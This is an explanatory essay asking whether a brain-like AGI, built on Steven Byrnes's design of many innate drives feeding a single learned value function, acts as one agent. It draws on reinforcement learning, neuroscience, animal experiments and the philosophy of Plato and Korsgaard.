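# Does a single learned value function make a brain-like AGI one agent, despite its many innate drives?

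## What is brain-like AGI, and what would make it one agent?

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that could do any intellectual work people can do, and that would learn and make choices by principles similar to those of the human brain. The most detailed account of how it might work is a series of essays by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, first published in 2022 and revised in 2026. In his design, a small set of fixed circuits supplies many innate drives, such as hunger, curiosity and the avoidance of pain, while a far larger set starts out empty and learns over the machine's lifetime.

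Such a machine would have many sources of motivation but one central, learned estimate of how good each plan is. Byrnes thinks its parts are best understood as gears in one machine. Others think a mind with many drives is more like a coalition of *sub-agents*, parts that have their own goals and act to advance them. The disagreement matters for predicting what the machine would do. Knowing one set of preferences, however complicated, is enough in principle to predict a single agent, but predicting a coalition also requires knowing which sub-agents currently have the most influence and how they are affecting each other.

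### Reward, value, actor and critic

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. After each action, a rule called the *reward function* returns a number for how well things are going at that moment. In a chess program, the number might be 1 for a winning move and 0 for every other move.

Rewards tend to come late, and a chess program with nothing else to go on would have no way to choose its twelfth move. So many designs add a second quantity, *value*, which is the total reward the program can expect from here on. Textbooks write the value of a situation $s$ as

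$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s\,\right]$$

where $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the rewards still to come and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Nobody hands the program this function. It has to learn an estimate from the rewards it meets, and the estimate can be wrong. The component that holds the estimate is the *critic*. The component that proposes actions is the *actor*, and over time it shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

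*Model-based* reinforcement learning adds a learned model of the world, which the program can use to predict where a plan would lead before carrying it out. A child who burns a hand on a stove and never touches it again has learned by reinforcement. If the child also refuses to fetch a ball from behind the stove, predicting that reaching for it could lead to another burn, the child is using a model too.

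The many drives of a brain-like AGI belong to the reward function, and the single estimate belongs to the critic. The critic predicts one total, whatever went into it, which partly explains how a single evaluator can draw on many motives. Byrnes puts a lot of emphasis on the reward function. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the 2026 announcement of the revised essays, Byrnes uses the example of MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model and plays chess, Go and Atari games. Byrnes writes that if its reward function always returned zero, MuZero would make random moves forever and would not start to care about justice or anything else.

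### The two subsystems

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into a *Learning Subsystem*, which learns from scratch, and a *Steering Subsystem*, which does not. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its adjustable connections begin at random settings, so its early outputs are useless to the animal. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome lays down most of its wiring in advance. Byrnes compares its contents to the dull, specific rules in tax software. One of the brain's rules is "when cold, get goosebumps". Another covers undernourishment: produce hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce fertility and growth, and dull pain.

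Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about whether the cortex really starts out empty, but engineers could build a machine on this plan either way.

The Steering Subsystem has no access to what the rest of the brain understands. The cortex learns concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce during life, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. So, on Byrnes's account, the brain needs two sets of sensory equipment. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's visual field often means a diving bird, and the mouse's brainstem has its own crude detector for such shapes, connected directly to the circuits for running away. The visual cortex might learn the same pattern, but evolution could not wire it to those circuits because the pattern has no fixed location in the cortex.

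An innate drive is therefore different from a goal. The drive is a component of the reward function, while an explicit goal such as "I want to get out of debt" grows out of some mixture of drives and a great deal of learned content. Byrnes warns against expecting a one-to-one match between innate circuits and the words people use for their motives. This makes it hard to count sub-agents by counting drives, since many drives might contribute to the same goal and a single drive might contribute to several conflicting ones.

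In a machine, the programmers would choose the drives. Byrnes expects that the machine would need some drives to work at all. Curiosity is the main candidate, at least early in training, because a system that knows nothing yet has no other reason to explore. A drive to attend to people, language or technology may be another. The human social instincts, which underlie guilt, loyalty and sympathy, would be present only if somebody worked out how they operate and persuaded developers to include them. The programmers could choose any other drives, including ones that no animal has had, such as a drive to raise a company's bank balance or to invent a better solar cell.

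### One cycle of thought

Byrnes illustrates the design with a person who is downstairs, feels cold, and thinks of going up to fetch a sweater. The cycle begins in the *Thought Generator*, roughly the cortex, which combines the actor with the world model. A "thought" here is whatever the cortex is doing at that moment, whether perceiving, remembering, planning, or issuing a command to stand up. The senses and the world model limit which thoughts can come up, so the cold person can imagine wearing the sweater but cannot simply think that it is already on.

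The thought then goes to the *Thought Assessors*, learned predictors that each take the activity in the Thought Generator as input and forecast one signal of the Steering Subsystem. An essay in *Asterisk* puts their number in Byrnes's model at perhaps hundreds to thousands. One may forecast goosebumps, another flight from a predator, another tears. The one that forecasts *valence*, the overall evaluation of the thought as good or bad, corresponds to the critic. Together the forecasts form a scorecard, a standard list of quantities that the fixed circuits can use. This solves the soy sauce problem, because those circuits could never interpret the learned concepts that make up the thought itself.

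The Steering Subsystem receives the scorecard along with information of its own about pain, blood sugar, taste, smell and so on. From these it computes hormone releases and reflexes, and it also computes the actual valence. It can arrive at that number in two ways:

- It can *defer*, which means that it copies the valence guess from the scorecard and returns it as the verdict. During the thirty seconds on the stairs nothing has yet happened that the fixed circuits would register as good. The guess is positive, because sweaters have led to warmth before, and the copied guess keeps the person climbing.
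- It can *override*, which means that it ignores the guess and substitutes a value from its own circuitry. When the sweater is on, innate circuits for warmth and touch produce a positive valence whatever the prediction was. A stubbed toe on the way up would have produced a negative one.

Byrnes doubts that real circuits switch cleanly between the two, and suggests something like a weighted average. If $\hat v$ is the learned guess, $u$ the Steering Subsystem's independent calculation and $w$ a weight between 0 and 1, the verdict would be

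$$v = (1-w)\,\hat v + w\,u .$$

Deferring means $w=0$ and overriding means $w=1$. Each signal has its own weight, which can change from moment to moment, so the same brain may defer on valence while overriding on goosebumps.

A change inside the body can be enough to cause an override. Suppose an animal has learned to expect a disgusting mouthful of brine at a certain place, so its valence guess for going there is strongly negative. Then its body runs short of salt. A different Thought Assessor predicts "salt, very soon", and the fixed circuits combine that prediction with the salt deficit to produce a positive verdict, even though the valence guess is still negative. A hardwired rule about salt has let one learned prediction outweigh another.

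In the last step, if the verdict is positive enough, the thought stays, gets stronger, and can drive muscles and bring up further thoughts. If the verdict is bad, the Thought Generator replaces the thought with another. Meanwhile, the signals that the Steering Subsystem actually issued correct the assessors, and the Thought Generator gradually comes to produce more thoughts with high valence.

Choosing between two options usually takes more than one turn of this cycle. Byrnes holds that a full thought is a pattern spread across most of the cortex, so "go to the gym" and "go to the café" would need the same neurons in different states and have to take turns. For example, a fish on its way to its cave passes the turning to a reef where it often feeds. For a moment, the plan of turning right replaces the plan of going home and gets its own valence. If that valence is lower than the old plan's,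 the old plan comes back. Fragments of rival plans can compete side by side before either fills the cortex, but complete plans compete through a single valence signal, one plan at a time.

### What is single in this design, and what is plural

At any moment there is one actual valence and one predictor of it. Most other things in the design are plural. It has many drives in the reward function, many assessors besides the one for valence, and many outputs that do not depend on valence. For example, a mouse dashes from a diving bird because of a circuit that starts and ends in the brainstem, and Byrnes notes that such wiring makes sense wherever a single mistake would be fatal. Similarly, a sad thought can bring tears even if it is discarded within half a second.

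The phrase "a single learned value function" therefore fits while the Steering Subsystem defers to the learned function's guess, because that guess then contains all the information that decides which thoughts stay. During a full override, the guess contributes nothing, and the verdict comes from fixed rules that may use other learned predictions as inputs. The design guarantees a single verdict at every moment, but not that the verdict always has the same source.

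Byrnes argues that a machine with two sources for one number does not contain two agents, because neither subsystem could act as an agent alone. The Learning Subsystem cannot hold on to any thought, including a thought about how to get its way, unless that thought is evaluated favourably. The Steering Subsystem has no picture of the world and no plans for the future; it maps inputs to outputs by rules. This argument seems right, and it rules out the popular picture of a rational cortex fighting a scheming "lizard brain". But it doesn't rule out a division within the Learning Subsystem, between learned habits and plans that each earned high valence in different circumstances, or a division along the lines of the drives.

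### Who else proposes this, and how far along it is

Like Byrnes, Yann LeCun combines fixed rewards with a trained critic, in an architecture he proposed in 2022 as chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules, including a cost module that computes a single number for the agent's "discomfort". Within this module, the intrinsic cost is hardwired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent, while a trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest estimated cost. In his full paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification can be allowed to change the intrinsic cost, since otherwise behaviour could collapse or drift in bad directions. Byrnes quotes this passage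 in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

In LeCun's version, a further module, the configurator, prepares the others for the task at hand, including the cost module, possibly by adjusting their parameters. This bears on whether the machine is one agent, because it would still compute one number at a time but could weigh things differently when cooking than when driving.

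David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will have to learn mainly from their own interaction with the world, and that the field should return to value functions and world models, which chatbot training had largely bypassed. They want rewards to come from measurable facts, and they mention two ways to handle the abundance of such facts. One is to build many separate agents that each maximise a single signal. The other, which they develop, is to combine the signals. For example, a neural network could turn a user's goal of getting fitter into one reward computed from heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback keeps adjusting this network, so the reward function is not fixed in Byrnes's sense or LeCun's. Silver and Sutton add that one may also regard the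 user's feedback as the one overall reward, and the shifting combination of signals as a means of maximising it. On that view the overall reward stays constant, but it depends partly on the user's mind.

None of these designs exists in full. Byrnes calls the brain's algorithm a yet-to-be-invented variation on model-based reinforcement learning. He guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but is unsure of both ends of that range. The sympathetic essay in Asterisk says that the details of the theory are far from validated and that Byrnes's hypotheses about particular circuits are not yet fully worked out. Meta AI's list of open questions included how exactly to train the critic and how to build the configurator.

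Whether anyone will need such a design is disputed. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects superintelligence to come from a brain-like system and not from large language models, the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people in AI safety and governance work from the opposite expectation. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* supports the majority view by arguing that language models still improve with scale and that, while they do, the leading laboratories have no motive to gamble on something new. Byrnes's counterexample is founding a company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help, which the 2026 announcement describes as wildly beyond the models of the day. But by late 2026 agents built on language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or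 more. If language models do reach superintelligence, the brain's design may have little bearing on the AI that people build, as Asterisk concedes. The question of unity would still apply to any system that trains one critic on many fixed rewards, and model-based reinforcement learning is already used for games and robots.

### Four tests of unity

Philosophers were arguing about whether inner conflict reveals more than one agent long before value functions were invented. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether we learn with one part of ourselves, feel anger with another and desire food with a third, or whether the whole soul is at work each time. He argues from the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same part of itself and in relation to the same object. A thirsty man sometimes refuses to drink. Thirst, simply as thirst, only pulls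 him towards drinking, so Plato concludes that a different part of the soul must hold him back. He calls the part that holds the man back reason and the part that pulls him towards drinking appetite.

The story of Leontius adds a third part, anger. Leontius notices corpses at the place of execution and wants to look, but is disgusted at wanting to. He covers his head for a while, then gives in, runs up to the bodies and shouts at his own eyes to take their fill. His anger opposes his desire, so the two must differ. Anger must also differ from reason. Glaucon tells Socrates that small children are full of rage well before they can reason, and Socrates agrees and adds that animals show the same thing.

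In Byrnes's design, one thought can score high on both "something sweet soon" and "pain soon", with different circuits producing the two forecasts. Plato could use such conflicts to argue that the system has distinct parts, but his principle about opposites doesn't show that those parts are agents. In his own example, an archer seems to push the bow away and pull it closer at once, and Socrates corrects this by saying that one hand pushes and the other pulls. Both hands still belong to one archer. To be an agent, a part must also have aims of its own and act to achieve them. Leontius's anger, which takes sides and scolds, looks a little like that, but thirst does not. Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, suggests that the answer depends on what one means by a self. If a self is a *persona*, something like a personality or a set of commitments that emerges from mental activity,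 then one person may well contain several in conflict. If it is the *substrate* that makes mental activity possible, conflict among personas leaves it undivided. In these terms, the machinery of verdicts in a brain-like AGI is substrate, and we can infer rather little from its unity about how many personas might form on top.

Christine Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that the unity of a person rests on practical need. She is replying to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. Korsgaard grants this for the sake of argument but denies that a person's unity ever rested on such a fact. Surgeons have sometimes cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of a patient's brain, and in certain experiments the halves then work separately. If the halves disagreed about what to do and each sent its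 own orders to the limbs, the body would try to do two things and accomplish neither. The halves would have to reach some settlement, and so must the conflicting motives in an ordinary person, because, in Korsgaard's words, "you have only one body with which to act".

A second element comes from the experience of deliberating. Even if the strongest desire in fact simply wins, a person who deliberates seems, from the inside, to stand over their desires and choose among them for reasons. Choosing this way requires a principle that the person treats as their own. The same need extends over time, because careers, friendships and even regular exercise make sense only for someone who will still be there later to continue them. Korsgaard compares a person to a state rather than a nation. A nation is a group of people with a shared territory and history. They become a state when they adopt a procedure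 for settling disputes and making plans, which lets them act as one without adding anyone to the population.

This fits Byrnes's design surprisingly well, because the cycle of thought and verdict is a procedure for settling disputes. It also shows how undemanding the argument from the body is. A ship with a mutinous crew has only one rudder, and it will go somewhere. Software may not even have the one rudder. A brain-like AGI could operate many machines at once, and Korsgaard allows that with different technology the human body might no longer be the basic unit of agency. Byrnes, for that matter, is happy to count a group of billions of cooperating AGIs as one AGI. So "one agent" can mean several things, and they come apart. Four of them can serve as tests:

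1. The system takes one action at a time. Whatever goes on inside, it does not carry out two plans that defeat each other.
2. It has one standard for comparing options. A single scale ranks every option, whichever drive the option serves.
3. Its preferences are consistent. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, and a mere change in how it thinks about an option does not reverse the ranking.
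4. It agrees with itself about changes to itself. Given the power to alter its own drives, it does not make an alteration in one state that it would undo in another, and no part of it works to block what the rest has chosen.

Korsgaard's point about having one body supports only the test of action. The standpoint of deliberation supports the requirement of one standard, and a life that extends over time supports the requirements of consistency and agreement about self-change.

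A system can pass one test for being a single agent and fail another. A coalition government passes laws one at a time, but its members may agree on them by trading votes, without anyone ever ranking all the options on one scale. Byrnes's design does have a common scale, since every thought receives a valence and all valences are numbers of the same kind. Its preferences can still be inconsistent, because valences attach to thoughts, and the same outcome can figure in different thoughts. Suppose staying at home has a valence of 0, a holiday pictured as a beach has +3, and the same holiday pictured as an airport queue has −2. The machine books the holiday when it thinks of the beach, cancels when it thinks of the queue, then books again when it thinks of the beach, paying a fee each time, even though it uses the same scale throughout.

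Agreement matters more when the machine considers changing itself, because editing a drive also changes the standard for judging later edits. In Byrnes's design, the same assessors evaluate the thought "remove my drive for curiosity" and the thought of fetching a sweater, and they do so in the same way. The machine will therefore always be able to evaluate a self-change when it considers one. Whether it would reach the same evaluation an hour later, when a different drive is strong, depends on what the critic has learned about all the drives together.

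## What happens to conflicting drives when one value function learns from all of them?

A critic can learn about all the drives together only if something first combines them into one signal. Byrnes argues that any animal or machine that acts has to combine its drives. In his example, someone is deciding whether to sit on the couch or go to the gym. Tiredness, boredom and vanity may all affect the choice, but the person will end up doing one thing, so the brain must weigh them against each other somehow. A single reward signal is one way to do that, and Byrnes has heard of no other that makes sense to him.

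### Does choosing require a common scale?

Byrnes thinks the argument may apply even to bacteria. Many of them alternate between swimming straight and tumbling, which points them in a random new direction. If they tumble less often while conditions are improving, they drift towards better places. Byrnes speculates that a bacterium may merge its readings of food, toxins and temperature into one measure of how well it is doing, and that changes in this measure set how often it tumbles. He cannot think of another way for a bacterium to seek food and avoid toxins at once.

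An experiment partly supports him. In *Collective responses of bacteria to a local source of conflicting effectors*, Livne and Vaknin (2022) filled a 45-millimetre channel with the gut bacterium *E. coli* and put an attractive chemical and a harmful one together at one end. *E. coli* has several kinds of receptor, but they all act on a shared signalling pathway that controls the switch between swimming and tumbling, so their signals merge. When the harmful chemical was acid, the bacteria gathered some distance from the source, where there was less attractant but also less acid. When it was indole, a substance common in the gut, the population split, with some bacteria gathering around the source and others far from it. That makes sense if the merged signal had two peaks and each bacterium moved towards the nearer one.

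A merged signal therefore need not produce a compromise or be a simple sum of good and bad. Extra attractant in the acid drove the bacteria *further* from the source, apparently because it weakened a receptor response that otherwise draws them towards acid.

Theorists of choice often make a stronger version of Byrnes's argument, claiming that options could not compete at all without values on a common scale. The philosopher Spurrett (2009), in *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?*, reviews important statements of this view and concludes that the strong form fails. A robot could choose without a common scale by following a fixed list: if something is about to hit it, move away; otherwise, if the battery is low, recharge; otherwise, explore. The robot always does one thing at a time, yet nothing in it compares the value of recharging with the value of exploring. Spurrett takes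 the failure of the strong form as a reason to reconsider whether people and other complex living things are agents in any straightforward sense.

A more modest argument for the common scale is that it makes choices more efficient. The robot with the list will abandon a nearly finished job the moment its battery falls below the threshold, while a robot that could compare the value of finishing with the value of recharging might finish first. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) similarly argues that representing the expected values of actions helps an animal when those actions have many kinds of drawbacks and benefits. But producing and using these representations also takes resources, and Spurrett holds that no organism does it completely and consistently. An animal might have detailed preferences among foods and still switch between foraging and other activities by some cruder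 mechanism.

In his most careful wording, Byrnes says a common currency is the only practical way for an algorithm to make good *foresighted* decisions. This criticism doesn't refute that claim, because a fixed list has no foresight. Carruthers also reports, in *On Valence*, that researchers increasingly think valence is the common currency of intuitive decisions in people and other animals. The designers of a brain-like AGI would build in a common scale whether or not evolution gave brains one.

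A machine that values its drives on a common scale can still divide its time among them. Suppose it has ten hours to split between eating and winning status. If the reward is $2e + s$, where $e$ and $s$ are the hours spent on each, the best plan is to eat for all ten. If the reward is $2\log e + \log s$, each further hour on the same drive adds less than the one before, and the best plan is to eat for about 6 hours 40 minutes and seek status for 3 hours 20 minutes. Byrnes makes the same point with an unweighted version of the logarithmic formula. Dividing time among several drives is therefore not evidence that a machine contains several agents.

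### How the critic learns a total

The critic learns by *temporal-difference* learning, which corrects a prediction using whatever comes next, even if that is only a later prediction. In the textbook version, the update after moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward received on the way and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the gap between the critic's new estimate and its earlier one. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap each update closes.

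Suppose a party brings +4 from a social drive and −1 from tiredness, and nothing of interest follows it, so that $V(s')$ is zero. The reward function adds the two and passes on $r = 3$. With a learning rate of 0.5, a critic that starts with no opinion of parties learns as follows:

| Party | Guess before | Prediction error | Guess after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
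| 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.63 | 0.38 | 2.81 |

After $n$ parties the guess is $3(1 - 0.5^n)$, which approaches 3. The critic stores only this total, whereas a design with one critic per drive would store 4 and −1 separately. A party worth +10 for company and −7 for exhaustion would produce the same guesses. When the next invitation arrives, the machine doesn't need to weigh sociability against tiredness, because the critic has already learned their net value.

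However, the critic cannot separate the total into each drive's contribution. If parties begin to end early and no longer cause tiredness, it cannot just remove the −1 for tiredness. It must learn the new total from experience, moving from 3 to 3.5 to 3.75 and so on toward 4.

Byrnes thinks the brain's valence guess approximates the value set by the *next* override, rather than the sum of all future rewards as in the textbook version. As everyday evidence, he points out that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty. He doesn't feel strongly that brains must work this way, and he expects the truth to be somewhat messier.

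The difference matters for the party if the fun comes at nine and the exhaustion at midnight. A textbook critic with little discounting still learns a value of about 3. In Byrnes's version, the outcome depends on what the person is thinking. If the same thought, "I'm at the party", is active at both times, the critic's guess moves towards +4 and then towards −1, and with a small learning rate it stays near their average, 1.5. If the thoughts at nine and at midnight are quite different, each acquires its own value, and the exhaustion will not count against going unless the person thinks ahead to it. Byrnes is happy with this consequence. He imagines a jelly bean that he can eat now, but if he does, a monster will bite his arm off tomorrow. He says he would leave it alone because he would be explicitly thinking about tomorrow. So with his critic, the person has to settle more of the conflict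 by thinking at the moment of choice.

Thinking can change the values too, without any new reward. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes describes mixed feelings about going to the gym, which is attractive as a way to keep a New Year's resolution and unattractive as a loud, cold room. When one of these thoughts leads straight to the other, the same learning rule moves the value of the first toward the value of the second. Say the resolution starts at +4 and the cold room at −2, with a learning rate of 0.25. Passing from the resolution to the room lowers the resolution to 2.5. Passing back raises the room to about −0.9. After enough switching, the resolution is less inspiring and the room less off-putting. Byrnes thinks the brain can also suspend this learning for a moment, since otherwise an alarm clock that went off while someone was doing algebra would change the value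 of whatever step the person had just tried.

### Which thought gets the credit?

So far the party has been a single item with a single value, but a thought about a party has parts. Byrnes proposes that the valence guess is roughly additive over those parts, with weights that depend on what the person is attending to. A simple version of the party thought has two, "friends" and "late night":

$$\hat v = w_F x_F + w_L x_L$$

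Each $x$ is 1 when its concept is active and 0 otherwise, and each $w$ is the value the critic has learned for that concept. After an error, the critic adjusts only the weights of the active concepts. This step, called credit assignment, determines which concepts become more or less valued.

If the machine has only ever experienced friends and late nights together, the two weights always change together, and each ends up at 1.5. Their sum is correct for a party, but part of the credit for the friends has gone to late nights. The critic therefore gives a positive value to staying up late alone, even though every late night has brought −1. A few late nights of solitary work will correct this, because only $w_F = 4$ and $w_L = -1$ predict both 3 for a party and −1 for a late night alone.

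So the critic does hold a +4 and a −1, but they are attached to concepts rather than drives. In richer cases, the value of "friends" could combine affection, vanity and an expectation of food, and the critic would keep no record of what went into it. The conflict between two drives has become a difference in value between two things the machine can think about, and the machine can use that difference by looking for friends who meet at lunchtime.

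The additive rule has exceptions. For example, the thought of a hated enemy's defeat is pleasant even though it includes the enemy. Byrnes attributes such cases largely to overrides from innate social drives, which need not be additive, and admits that he may not have worked out all the details. This makes the rule hard to refute, because he can attribute an exception to an override until someone identifies the circuit responsible.

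Byrnes says that, as a first approximation, whatever thought is active when the signal arrives gets the credit. This crude rule avoids a problem with the textbook method, in which value moves back from an outcome by one time step per attempt. If each step lasts 0.3 seconds, someone would need to take around ten million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead. Under Byrnes's rule, a single good lunch can raise the value of the whole trip to the restaurant, because the concept "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus as well as at the first bite of the sandwich.

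The rule also makes timing important. Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's television, when somebody punches him in the back. If the learning happened instantly, his brain would associate the pain with the television programme, and thinking about the programme would make him brace for a blow. He believes the brain mostly avoids this by moving attention to the pain before the update, though a trace of the false association may remain.

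Some predictors have built-in biases about which cues they learn from. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they do not easily learn the reverse pairings. Byrnes suggests this may be because the nausea predictor receives signals about taste but none about sound. Nausea also turns an animal against what it tasted a few hours earlier, which is about how long a poison takes to work. Neurons that represent taste seem to stay in a marked state for those hours so that they can still be linked to the nausea. This bias is sensible on average, but an animal will sometimes learn to avoid a harmless food because it ate it before the onset of a stomach bug.

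The first concept that predicts a reward well tends to keep the credit. If "a party at Anna's" already predicts 3 and the reward is 3, the prediction error is zero, so a new guest gains no value, even if that guest is the real reason for the fun. Psychologists call this effect *blocking*. A later concept can displace the first only if it predicts the reward better. Someone who wins a prize while wearing lucky underwear may give the underwear some of the credit that belongs to hard work, and if the two always go together, experience will not correct the mistake.

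Knowing the facts is not enough to fix such errors. Byrnes has read about cocaine and fully expects it to produce intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him more or less unmoved because his valence guess has no first-hand experience to learn from. The same could be true of the hangover after a party. A person or a machine may have some deliberate influence over credit assignment, but learning about a conflict usually requires experiencing it.

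None of these mistakes creates a rival decision-maker. The machine with the lucky underwear still assigns a single value to each thought, even if some of those values are mistaken. But the mistakes make its motives harder to read, because it can learn to value things that no drive ever rewarded and to value the right things in the wrong proportions.

### What learning leaves unsettled

In Byrnes's descriptions, even a well-trained system can feel tension between drives, so learning doesn't reduce every conflict to assigning credit and computing one accurate number. Someone who is very sleepy and very hungry can't satisfy both drives, he writes, so the drives "duke it out" and one of them wins. In his design, this means that the drives contribute to one valence in opposite directions, and the result can change from one thought to the next. They are not two planners fighting, since neither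 drive can plan.

The change happens partly because only one whole thought is active at a time. Byrnes compares the cortex to a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that can store a dozen memories as stable patterns of activity but can settle into only one at a time. Johnson and Redish reported in 2007 that recordings from the hippocampus suggest rats at a fork in a maze represent the two routes one after the other. Byrnes suspects that this kind of comparison evolved from something like the bacterium's run and tumble, with a new thought in place of a new direction.

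Drives can still conflict when thoughts take turns, because each thought contains its own selection of concepts and the critic evaluates that selection. *Valence & Normativity* gives the example of a smoker who wants to quit. When the thought of a cigarette is mostly about the taste and the relief, its valence is positive and the smoker lights up. When the smoker imagines the scene from outside and sees a person failing to quit, the valence is negative and the smoker doesn't light up. Both thoughts will come up at different times. The smoker will therefore waver even if the critic has perfectly learned the value of every concept involved, because the critic's knowledge doesn't determine which concepts come to mind.

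Further learning can reduce the wavering. Byrnes expects intelligent machines to have circular preferences, as people do, and to straighten out the ones they notice. Spotting when two plans defeat each other helps satisfy nearly all of an agent's other preferences, so the habit tends to acquire positive valence and grow stronger. He compares this to traders making a market's prices more consistent by finding discrepancies to exploit. This seems plausible for conflicts with visible consequences, such as paying to book and cancel the same holiday. The habit helps less with inconsistencies that go unnoticed, and Byrnes allows that a smarter system may just have subtler ones.

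Learning also can't prepare the critic for every state of the body. Suppose the critic has settled on 3 for parties, but tonight the machine is exhausted, and its fixed circuits calculate −5. If the verdict gives the two equal weight, it is

$$v = 0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -1$$

and the machine stays at home, although the critic's guess is still positive. The verdict then serves as a correction. With the earlier learning rate of 0.5, the guess falls from 3 to 1. If exhaustion is part of the active thought, some of the correction goes to "parties when exhausted", which is where it belongs. If it is not, parties in general take the blame for one bad evening.

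Whether a present need can affect behavior without prior learning seems to depend on how soon the outcome will arrive. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) compares two experiments on rats. Rats that were short of salt acted as if they knew that salt water would now be especially satisfying, although they had never drunk it in that condition. Thirsty rats acted as if they did not know that sugar water is especially satisfying to a thirsty animal unless they had tried it while thirsty before. According to Byrnes, the fixed circuits can override the valence guess for salt because the taste is only seconds away. For anything further off, rodents seem to rely on the valence guess alone, so a need can shape their longer plans only through what the critic has already learned.

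He thinks people's current needs affect even their plans for a time when those needs will have passed. Someone with terrible nausea who phones a bakery to order a cake for next week knows the nausea will be gone by then, but still finds the call unpleasant because the thought of the cake weakly activates a predictor of eating. The caller may place the order because the cake's learned value outweighs the nausea, or because they shift their attention to being a sensible person who plans ahead. Either way, the conflict occurs during the call, even if the caller has eaten many cakes before.

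A system can also be at odds with itself on outputs other than valence. Byrnes recalls crying when a boss shouted at him, though he very much didn't want to. The predictor that triggers tears learns from its own signal, which tracks when crying has occurred, not whether crying is a good idea. He concedes that the Thought Generator and the Thought Assessors are in this sense working at cross-purposes. That fits awkwardly with the picture of gears in one machine, although a predictor of tears has no plans and can't look for ways to win.

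Learning sometimes ends a conflict permanently. The psychiatrist David Burns has described wanting to join the stage crew of a school play while being afraid of heights. A teacher had him stand at the top of a twelve-foot ladder until the fear suddenly went away, after about fifteen minutes. Byrnes interprets this as the fear predictor forecasting danger until Burns's brainstem, detecting no change, shut down the alarm, and the mismatch then correcting the predictor. One anecdote is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, but if he is right, the fear vanished because it rested on a false prediction. Hunger, by contrast, will return however accurate the predictions become, because the body will need food again.

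Byrnes's account of training implies that learning can resolve only some conflicts between drives. With enough experience, upward and downward overrides of the critic's guess should balance, so that the *average* error in a familiar situation is zero even though individual errors continue. Learning can therefore correct mistaken forecasts and settle any trade-off between drives that recurs in a form the critic can recognise. It can't settle conflicts that depend on which aspect of a plan comes to mind and on what the body needs at the time.

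## Would a separate value function for each drive behave differently?

In the design discussed so far, the drives merge into one reward before the critic learns from them, but they could also merge later. An engineer could give each drive, such as hunger or thirst, its own reward signal and critic, and have the machine add up the critics' forecasts whenever it chooses an action. Byrnes has heard of no sensible alternative to a single reward signal, but this is one, and people have built it. It looks more like a coalition than a single critic does, but whether it behaves like a coalition depends on what each critic forecasts.

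### When many critics equal one

The comparison is easiest with a slightly different kind of value. $V(s)$ scores a situation, while $Q(s,a)$ scores taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carrying on by some rule of behaviour. Researchers call such a rule a *policy* and write it as $\pi$. Suppose the total reward is a fixed weighted sum of the rewards from each drive, $r = \sum_j w_j r_j$. The critic for drive $j$ learns to predict that drive's rewards alone:

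$$Q_j^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_{j,1} + \gamma r_{j,2} + \gamma^2 r_{j,3} + \dots \mid s,a\right]$$

Now multiply each critic's forecast by its drive's weight and add them all up. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the terms can be regrouped by time step:

$$\sum_j w_j Q_j^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_j w_j r_{j,1} + \gamma \sum_j w_j r_{j,2} + \dots \,\Big|\, s,a\Big] = Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

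The right-hand side is exactly what a single critic would learn from the total reward, so a machine that chooses by the sum of its critics' values will make the same choices with forty critics as with one.

In simple cases the two designs also match throughout learning. In the party example (+4 for company, −1 for tiredness), a social critic's guess goes from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5 over three parties, and a tiredness critic's guess goes from 0 to −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875. The sums are 1.5, 2.25 and about 2.63, the same as the single critic's guesses. If parties later stop being tiring, separate critics adjust no faster than a single one, because the tiredness critic also has to unlearn its −1 from experience. If the critics are neural networks, the two designs will make different errors and match only approximately, but the target total is still the same.

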